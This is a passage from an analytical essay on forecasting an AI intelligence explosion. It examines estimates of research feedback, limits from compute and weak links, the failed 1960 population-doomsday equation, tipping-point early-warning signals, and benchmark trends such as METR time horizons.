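Whether a singularity occurs depends surprisingly little on the size of each improvement. Adding the same small amount to $A$ each generation is enough if generation times shrink fast enough, but otherwise even enormous improvements won't produce one.

We can see the effect by applying the $r = 1.2$ equation in three-month steps, with each step's gain depending on $A$ at its start. After four years $A$ is about 400 instead of 38,000. After five years, when the continuous version has passed its singularity, $A$ is about 8,300. Three months is realistic because, according to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take that long or longer. Companies might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an already trained model, but nobody knows how far that can go.

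Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible takeoff in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerates as generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, AI improves exponentially again, but much faster, until it approaches some ceiling. In that scenario, extending the current trend would work before the acceleration, and extending the new one would work after it. The hard part would be predicting how much faster the new trend would be and how long it would last.

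Ord also warns against reading too much into rising growth rates. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity, though many people would take the first three months as the beginning of one. Whether there is a singularity depends on $f(A)$ at levels that AI hasn't reached, so measurements can't settle the question without assumptions about the shape of the curve.

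The choice of measure can mislead people too. An infinite METR time horizon would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests, and the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity. But a takeoff could be dangerous without a singularity, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

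To estimate the strength of the feedback, economists usually start with a model of research by Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much a larger workforce helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to $A$, we can replace $E$ with $A$, and the exponent on $A$ becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is Ord's $r$.

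Most published estimates are of a different quantity, the returns to research effort, which is $\lambda/\beta$. Economists often call this $r$ as well, but we can write it as $R$ to avoid confusion. The two are related by

$$r = 1 + \beta(R - 1)$$

$R$ and $r$ pass 1 together, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but they can imply different rates of acceleration. They are equal only when $\beta$ is 1 or when $R$ and $r$ are both 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, an $R$ of 1.9 means $r$ is 1.45, and the singularity in the worked example moves from 1.0 to 2.0 years.

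*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated $R$ in three areas of AI by comparing growth in published papers with estimates of software progress. The central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, both included values well below 1.

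Chan and colleagues used averages from this work, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, to calculate how progress would speed up once AI did all the research. Each doubling of $A$ would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. An endless series of these doublings would take only about 19 months in total, so the model goes from a tenfold acceleration to infinitely fast progress in roughly two months. Its forecast of the first 17 months might be useful, but its forecast of the last two can't be taken literally.

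The estimate of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers in larger groups usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. They hope that the ratio, $R$, is more reliable. But the speed of the takeoff depends on the difference, $\lambda - \beta$. If both exponents were half as large, $R$ would be unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

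The ratio is also hard to estimate. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from other fields, such as the "residual connections" borrowed from computer vision. Computing power grew quickly during the period, so some of the improvement credited to better software may be due to larger computers, which would make the estimates of $R$ too high. The estimates may be too low if they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget instead of paper counts, their figures implied an $R$ slightly under 1.

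### Limits from computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can build a data centre. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that computing power makes up about two thirds of the input to its research. They calculate that $R$ must be multiplied by about one third if the workforce grows while computing power stays fixed. This lowers one estimate from 1.9 to 0.6 and brings all their estimates below 1.

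In that calculation a larger workforce always helps, though by less than it would with more chips. A harsher model puts an absolute limit on the speed-up. Suppose researchers' labour $L$ and computing power $K$ have equal weight, and research effort is

$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is negative if each input is of little use without the other. As $L$ becomes unlimited, $E$ approaches $2^{-1/\rho}K$. For $\rho = -0.2$, this allows a speed-up of at most 32 times, close to the limit of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post that assesses the objection. The limit is only 4 for $\rho = -0.5$ and 1,024 for $\rho = -0.1$, so it depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

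History gives some evidence against a low limit. A commenter on the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. The post's author found this "pretty compelling" and moved towards values of $\rho$ closer to zero. But the argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because those need more computing power as the models grow.

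In another study, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether labour can replace computing power, and the result depended on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, labour can largely replace computing power. If experiments must keep pace with the largest models, labour and computing power are strong complements, and a software-only takeoff probably fails. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might learn to do it better.

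### Weak links

Human researchers can be a bottleneck as well. In a weak-link model, such as one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a project needs many different tasks, and doing some of them extremely well can't make up for doing others slowly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this idea to AI research. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, research effort can be no more than

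$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is now the number of human researchers and $\sigma$ is how easily one task can substitute for another. When $\sigma$ is zero, AI that does 90% of the tasks can raise research effort at most tenfold, because the humans can only concentrate on the remaining tenth. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. In both cases, making AI better at the tasks it already does can't raise the limit.

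Tadepalli concludes that a software-driven intelligence explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways. It must keep taking over more tasks, which raises the limit, and it must keep needing less compute to run, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. The returns on each kind of improvement must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 from taking over tasks, based on data on AI time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks, but only 1.07 from reducing the compute needed to run AI.

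Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws put both measures above 1. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and METR's 96 tasks may not resemble the full range of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough today for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

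Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09. Reaching the threshold of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be even further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over many months may understate the current gain.

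This result doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' calculation, which starts only after AI has taken over all the research. The feedback could be too weak now but strong enough by then. Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to that process then save almost nothing. Someone who measured the feedback during the spurt might wrongly expect the acceleration to last.

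Their models also include a feedback loop in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. This could remove the limit on computing power, but more slowly than better software could, because people have to build the chips and data centres.

### The population equation of 1960

Forecasters have already tested an equation with $r$ above 1 on a different subject. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. The three researchers assumed the reverse for humans, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at improving its living conditions. They arrived at

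$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. This is the growth equation with $r$ close to 2. It makes the population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe this would really happen.

The curve matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The forecast seemed to improve as the date approached. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

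| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | About 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | About 7.9 |

The equation continued to look good for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby lists follow-up articles in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. The doomsday date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

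The growth rate fell below the equation's forecast more than a decade before the population did. The equation predicted growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980. Anyone who checked only the total population in the intervening years would have thought the equation still held.

*1960* (Alexander 2019) explains that the model depended on a loop in which more people produced better technology, which supported more people. In the 1960s the loop began to break, as people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. The world totals showed little sign of this beforehand, but demographers who looked at individual countries had a better chance of foreseeing it, because birth rates in much of Europe had been falling since the nineteenth century.

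The long historical fit was also less impressive than it seemed. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the pattern with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population first grew exponentially, then gradually faster, and began to follow a curve like von Foerster's only around 1700. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with its singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well. Its exponent $r$ is about 1.85 instead of 2, so a modest change in the exponent moves the date by more than seventy years.

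This does not show that feedback in AI research will break down. Alexander suggests that AI might even restart the old loop, since a company could turn money into researchers without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. But von Foerster's group estimated their exponent to within about 1% from nearly two thousand years of data, and their forecast still failed because people's behaviour changed. Researchers studying AI have only a few years of data and a much less certain exponent.

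### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most valuable measurement may be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an intelligence explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The model produced an explosion in none of the fifth of draws where this rate was lowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it was highest.

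AI companies could publish much of the other missing data. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and there are no public figures for the last of these. Ho and Whitfill suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare their progress, to measure how far a lack of it limits research. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but several companies could collect them within weeks.

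Ord proposes that governments require leading companies to report their generation times. If these fell from six months to three and then stayed there, a singularity would look much less likely, even if each new model were a bigger improvement than the last. If they kept falling, forecasters would have to revise their predictions more often. Forecasters should track AI's growth rate as well as its level, since they could have seen years earlier from the population growth rate that the population equation was failing.

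These measurements would be more useful for predicting how fast a takeoff goes than where it ends. Chan and colleagues note that physical and computational limits must eventually push the returns to research below 1, but nobody knows how far AI can improve before then.

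## Whether tipping-point warning signals apply to AI progress

The growth models can't predict when a takeoff will happen until someone has measured the feedback well. Researchers who study lakes, hearts and the climate have tried to avoid this kind of problem by looking for statistical signs that a system is about to change abruptly. They hope the same signs will appear whatever the system is made of. If this worked for AI, forecasters could predict a takeoff without having the right model of it.

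### A ball in a flattening valley

Imagine a ball at the bottom of a valley. Gusts of wind push it a little way up the sides, and it rolls back. If the valley slowly gets shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each gust. Its average position stays near the bottom, so tracking only the average would miss the change. Eventually the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. The moment the valley disappears is a tipping point, and researchers call the slower recovery beforehand critical slowing down.

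An observer can detect the slower recovery from the ball's position alone. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the bottom at time $t$, measured at regular intervals of $\Delta t$, and let $\lambda$ be its recovery rate. (The symbols $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ had other meanings in the growth models.) Between one measurement and the next, a displacement shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$ and the wind adds a random push of typical size $\sigma$:

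$$x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows that $\alpha$ is also the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the next. If the wind doesn't change, the variance $V$ settles where $V = \alpha^2V + \sigma^2$, which gives

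$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

The table takes $\Delta t$ as 1.

| Recovery rate λ | Steps for a displacement to halve | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.6σ² |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 3.0σ² |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 0.95 | 10.5σ² |

Variance rises more steeply than autocorrelation as a tipping point approaches, but it also rises when the random shocks to the system get larger. Doubling the size of the shocks, $\sigma$, quadruples the variance and leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Researchers therefore usually want to see both rise before they suspect a tipping point.

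### A damaged drone

In a 2009 review, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed watching for these two signals. According to *Learning from the past* (2024), researchers later found them before abrupt changes in cardiology, ecology, climate science, engineering and geology. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* surveyed papers published between 2014 and 2017 and found that most reported significant signals, with only a few negative results.

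One of the better demonstrations is *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), which reports test flights of a four-propeller drone with increasingly damaged blades. The drone's software compensated for the damage, so a flight with 10% damage looked almost the same as a healthy one. The drone regularly flew out of control at around 30% damage, and sometimes at 15% in demanding conditions. Over 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% damage, the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds rose with the damage. It was higher for a drone with 15% damage than for a healthy one about 76% of the time, and for a drone with 10% damage 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

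van Beers and colleagues are clear about the limits. A rise in autocorrelation shows that the drone has become less stable, but not how far it is from losing control or why. An operator also needs readings from a healthy drone for comparison. And nothing in the signal indicates what happens afterwards. Even if the method worked perfectly for AI, it would help people forecast the end of the approach and would leave the aftermath as uncertain as before.

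### Tipping without a flattening valley

A ball can leave its valley in other ways. In noise-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape, but a chance run of strong gusts carries the ball over the ridge. In rate-induced tipping, the valley also keeps its shape but moves sideways too fast for the ball to follow. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) also describes shock-induced tipping, in which one big push drives the ball out. The flattening valley represents bifurcation-induced tipping, the only one of these types for which theory clearly predicts critical slowing down.

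If chance causes the tipping, a forecaster may be able to estimate the odds of it in a given year, but can't tell from the fluctuations which year it will happen. The destination could still be easy to predict. If there are only two valleys, a ball that leaves one will end up in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to this about superintelligence, though they would have to show that the landscape has only one other valley.

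When a system tips because conditions change too fast, the warning signals come late. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, simulated a ball in a moving valley with some random pushes. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the valley was moving fastest, and variance rose later. The ball was most likely to escape slightly after both signals appeared, but the valley was already slowing down by then. Waiting for a signal before trying to slow the valley would have meant missing the time when slowing it mattered most.

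Warning signals can come too late when conditions change quickly, even if the system does lose stability before it tips. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long duct until the air began a loud, self-sustaining oscillation, a fault that can destroy rocket engines. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillation started, but variance hardly rose until then. The faster they increased the heat, the less warning they got, and they concluded that at very fast rates there might be no time to act.

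### Missed transitions and false alarms

Sometimes the signals fail to appear. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) tested them on a simulated collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, with the rules for an alarm fixed in advance. Autocorrelation never reached its alarm threshold in 1,357 simulated years, and it fell below zero in the last few decades before the collapse. Variance crossed its threshold only briefly.

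Variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a transition instead of rising. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, showed that this happens if the valley gets narrower and steeper. Results from nature have also been mixed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

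False alarms are as much of a problem. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never have an abrupt transition. Chekroun and Lucarini give an extreme example with two interacting quantities whose underlying recovery rates never change. Variance still rises about a thousandfold and autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, which looks more alarming than a real approach to a tipping point.

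Many of the published successes show how often an alarm comes before a transition, but not how often one goes off without a transition, because researchers often test the signals on events they already know happened. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, point out that this sample is biased. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeoff next year, and that an alarm would go off before 80% of takeoffs. If alarms also go off in 30% of years without a takeoff, an alarm should raise the estimate to about 23%. If they go off in 80% of those years, an alarm should leave the estimate at 10%.

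### Honey bees

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, avoided the bias by including colonies that survived. They first confirmed that mathematical models of a bee colony have a tipping point of a kind that critical slowing down should precede. Then they simulated a declining colony. With one year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however frequent the measurements. With more than 27 years of data and frequent measurements, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days, which is far too long for a beekeeper to wait.

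Proverbio and colleagues also had temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were badly infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, and five were treated and survived. They compared the indicators by AUC, the chance that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
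|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too. The best indicator was whether the hive was getting colder, and it was also unreliable. Ten hives are too few to trust the exact scores, but the method failed even with a suitable tipping point and a sensor reading every 20 minutes. It is unlikely to do better on AI progress, where the data are much worse.

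### Signals hidden among other fluctuations

Real systems have many parts, and people usually can't measure only the one that is losing stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, worked out what happens when a measurement mixes that part with others that remain stable. If $d$ is the distance to the tipping point, the variance of the measurement is

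$$V = \frac{a}{\sqrt{d}} + b$$

The $a$ term comes from the part that is losing stability and grows as $d$ shrinks, while the $b$ term comes from everything else and stays the same.

Suppose $d$ starts at 1 and an alarm goes off when the variance has risen by 50%. If $b$ is zero, the alarm goes off when $d$ is about 0.44, a little over halfway to the tipping point. If $b$ is ten times $a$, it goes off when $d$ is about 0.024, after the system has covered nearly 98% of the distance. The variance still goes to infinity at the tipping point, as the simple theory predicts, but a warning that late is of very little use.

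Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that warning signals can be easier to detect in systems with inertia and friction, where autocorrelation sometimes rises faster. But they conclude that, in general, a lack of warning signals doesn't rule out an approaching transition, so a government that saw none in AI data would have little reason to feel reassured.

### Whether AI progress meets the conditions

The method works only if the system has a stable state that it returns to, and if whatever is pushing it towards the tipping point changes slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. People also need to measure the right variable many times.

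AI progress has no stable state, because it keeps growing. Forecasters could get round this by measuring how far AI is ahead of its trend or behind it, and checking whether the gaps close. The growth equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, where $r$ is the strength of the feedback, shows what they would find. Suppose a lucky discovery puts AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by a percentage $\delta$. If $g$ is the current growth rate, then

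$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -(1-r)\,g\,\delta$$

So the recovery rate is $(1-r)g$. When $r$ is 1, growth is exponential, the recovery rate is zero, and the lead never shrinks. An alarm based on autocorrelation would then sound constantly, even if AI kept growing exponentially for decades.

If $r$ starts below 1 and rises towards it, recovery slows down, much as the theory of tipping points predicts. With growth of 1.1 a year, a lead takes about 3.2 years to halve when $r$ is 0.8 and about 13 years when $r$ is 0.95. But forecasters would need decades of data to notice this slowdown, and if $r$ then reached 1.2, the takeoff would be over in less than five years.

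The forces driving AI progress aren't changing slowly either. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assume that the system recovers from a disturbance long before its conditions have changed much. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research that AI did largely on its own rose steeply between March and August 2026. A company could easily take that long to absorb a delayed chip delivery or a failed training run, so conditions may change much before it recovers.

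It isn't clear what the right variable would be. The drone researchers chose rotor speeds because these lie between the controller and the machine it controls, where lost stability should show up. In an intelligence explosion, the closest equivalent might be how much further progress each AI-made improvement leads to, but companies don't publish that. A benchmark score also depends on many other things, such as which tasks the test includes and how much effort a company put into them, and these add to $b$ in the formula above.

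Forecasters also have too few data points. In a review of methods for detecting abrupt transitions, Lehnertz (2024) explains that researchers usually divide a changing record into windows short enough for conditions to stay roughly constant, but that short windows give unreliable estimates. For the simple model of the ball, the typical error in an estimate of the autocorrelation is about $\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements. Suppose a forecaster has results for 50 leading AI models and compares the first 25 with the last 25. If the true autocorrelation is 0.6 throughout, each estimate will typically be off by about 0.16, so an apparent rise from 0.6 to 0.8 could easily be chance. The formula also requires measurements at regular intervals, and AI models don't come out that regularly.

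Even with perfect data, a forecaster could rely on warning signals only for some kinds of tipping, and an AI takeoff might be of another kind. A takeoff that began with one unexpected invention would be closer to shock-induced tipping. If it began because AI improved faster than companies could adapt their safeguards, it would be closer to rate-induced tipping.

The nuclear pile that Yudkowsky compared AI to suits the method much better. If each neutron produces 0.9 others on average, a small burst of extra neutrons falls by half in about 7 generations. At 0.999, it takes about 700. A physicist who kept adding small bursts would see them fade more slowly as the pile approached the threshold. An AI company could try something similar by giving its AI researchers one small improvement and counting the further improvements it led to without human help. Lehnertz calls this probing and warns that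 it can set off the transition it is meant to predict, since nobody knows in advance how small a push has to be to be safe.

No one appears to have published a test of critical slowing down on AI progress as a whole. The closest work is *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which looks for patterns in publication records that come before a surge of papers on a topic. It counts a topic as having exploded if its peak annual number of papers is at least three times its 2022 number. Part of the warning pattern is that the topic is new, meaning it first reached three papers a year within the past three years. This criterion does not measure recovery from disturbances, and the paper presents the pattern as a way to screen topics, not as a forecasting model. Publication records also track what researchers write about, which may be a poor guide to what AI can do.

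### Abrupt changes during training

The training of a single neural network is a more promising place to look for warning signals, because developers can take thousands of measurements and repeat the run. Some networks show what researchers call grokking, in which they first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, then much later suddenly start getting the new ones right.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to do modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They tracked how evenly each network's internal activity was spread over its dimensions. In all ten runs of their main experiment, this measure dropped before the network grokked. On average, the drop came 1,020 training steps before grokking, which occurred at about step 14,360. They could also use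 the measure to estimate how many steps remained, but with a 95% range of about 6,000 steps either way.

That is a real warning, though not one based on recovery rates. Like other such signals, it can give false alarms. Truong and colleagues saw the same drop in a simpler type of network that never grokked. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar problem with signals based on the geometry of training. One of them separated the tasks on which networks grokked from those on which they didn't, but only in hindsight.

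Grokking may also be the wrong kind of tipping for these warning signals. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studied very simple networks and found that they behaved like a ball that random pushes knock over a ridge. The pushes come from training on a small random batch of examples at each step. A network with an ordinary random start found the best solution in about 10 passes through the data. One deliberately started in a valley with a worse solution stayed there for about 5,500 passes, then escaped abruptly.

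The escape time was partly predictable. The logarithm of the waiting time rose in a nearly straight line as Ersoy and Wiesner reduced the training step size, which weakens the random pushes. A developer could therefore predict the typical wait from the training settings but would still know little about how long a particular run would take. If the average wait is 5,500 passes and the chance of escape is the same on every pass, one run in ten will escape within about 580 passes and one in ten will still be stuck after about 12,700.

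Researchers have found true critical slowing down in a language model, but it came too late to serve as a warning. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) examined how long a model's text takes to settle into a steady statistical pattern. When the model picked words with intermediate randomness, its text began taking longer to settle at around training step 100, which is also when the transition appeared.

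Even a reliable signal of this sort would cover only one training run. A company might learn from it that a model was about to acquire an ability, which would be useful for safety testing. Forecasting a takeoff would also require knowing which abilities matter and what the company would do with them.

### Markets and electric cars

Warning signals have done badly in financial markets, which produce far more data than AI progress does and can also change abruptly because of feedback, as when falling prices force people to sell. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested the signals before seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets and found that they differed from one event to the next. In *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026), indicators based on small investors' trades had AUC scores between 0.504 and 0.560, where 0.5 is chance, for predicting a change in how the market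 responds to large institutions. The paper's explanation is that herding among investors feeds on itself and builds too suddenly for warning signs to accumulate. An intelligence explosion would also feed on itself and might be just as sudden.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that crashes are more predictable than economists admit, but for a different reason. It finds that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 followed accelerating growth, often while volatility was steady or falling. If that is right, someone watching for rising variance would often have felt reassured just before a crash. People can at least look for accelerating growth in AI data, though, as Ord warns, a few periods of acceleration don't show where a curve is going.

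The results for the spread of a new technology are more encouraging. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) tracked the share of daily advert views on a British car-selling website that went to electric cars between 2018 and 2023. The share jumped after certain outside events and then fell back towards normal. Over the years it took longer to fall back, and its variance and autocorrelation rose. The share was growing overall, so the method can work with a changing resting state if the change is slow enough for people to see each return to it. According to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026), a later study, also co-led by Lenton, found similar signals in sales of conventional cars in Europe and China just before the pandemic.

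Both studies looked back at a technology whose rise was already well under way. To test whether the signals are useful, researchers would also have to look for them in products that attracted attention and then faded. But the same approach could work for AI adoption. When a company releases a new model, interest jumps and then partly fades. If the share of programming or customer service work that people give to AI took longer to fall back after each successive release, adoption might be close to sustaining itself. Such a forecast would cover the spread of AI through the economy and could miss a takeoff inside a single company.

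### Risks that build up gradually

Some of the harm people fear from AI might come from the kind of system that tipping-point warning signals were designed for. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe that AI could cause. In the decisive kind, which most writers have in mind, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative kind, smaller social and ethical harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

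Unlike AI progress, a society has stable states. For example, trust in the news may drop after a scandal over fake videos and then recover. If AI-generated fakes gradually wore that trust down, recovery might take longer after each scandal, and pollsters who asked the same question every week for years could detect the slowdown. Recovery from cyberattacks on an electricity grid or a payments system might slow in the same way. There appears to be no published test of this idea either.

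Simulations suggest that it could work but that the results would be easy to misread. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) found that in a model of how rumours spread, autocorrelation rises near the point at which a rumour can take off, but that high autocorrelation can be misleading on its own. Real polls would be harder to interpret because AI may also make scandals more frequent. Pollsters would have to work out whether trust was recovering more slowly or whether each new scandal was arriving before people had got over the last one.

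## Whether benchmarks and company data would show a takeoff coming

Even without tipping-point signals, forecasters can watch AI progress directly. A takeoff should eventually appear in benchmark scores or AI companies' own records, but these would be useful as a warning only if they showed the takeoff before most of it had happened.

### One high score or a lasting bend

Steady exponential progress makes a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling. An unusually good model puts one point above the line, while a takeoff would make the line steeper and keep it steeper. Nobody can confirm that lasting change until several more models have come out.

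Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, looked as if it might be the start of an upward bend in the capability trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. The size of the acceleration depends on where the bend starts. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times as fast) if it starts with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times as fast) if it starts with Opus 4.6.

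*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that the jump could be temporary, because Mythos seems to belong to a new class of larger models. METR's later study of Anthropic used about six more months of data. Its estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) is consistent with the smaller figure but not the larger one. So the trend stayed steeper, but a forecast made in April by extending the steepest line would have been badly wrong.

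Measurement error makes bends slow to detect. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) explains that its time-horizon estimates have usually had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. Suppose the doubling time suddenly falls from four months to two. After $t$ months, AI is ahead of the old trend by

$$\frac{t}{2} - \frac{t}{4} = \frac{t}{4}$$

doublings. It takes four months for the lead to reach a factor of two, the size of the error in a single measurement, and by then the time horizon has quadrupled. Forecasters can do somewhat better by comparing several models on the same tasks, since some of the errors then cancel out.

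Growth in a total can also speed up when growth in each of its parts is steady. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Measured progress in the best AI model could speed up in the same way if a company that had always improved faster took the lead from a slower one.

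### What the two main series show

METR revised its time-horizon tests in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the 50% time horizon on both the old and new tests.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tests | Doubling time, new tests | Growth per year, new tests |
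|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The first row under the new tests still uses old results for the earliest models.)

Changing the test tasks produced some of this acceleration. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. But the doubling time was already much shorter for recent models on the old tasks, so the change can't explain all of the acceleration.

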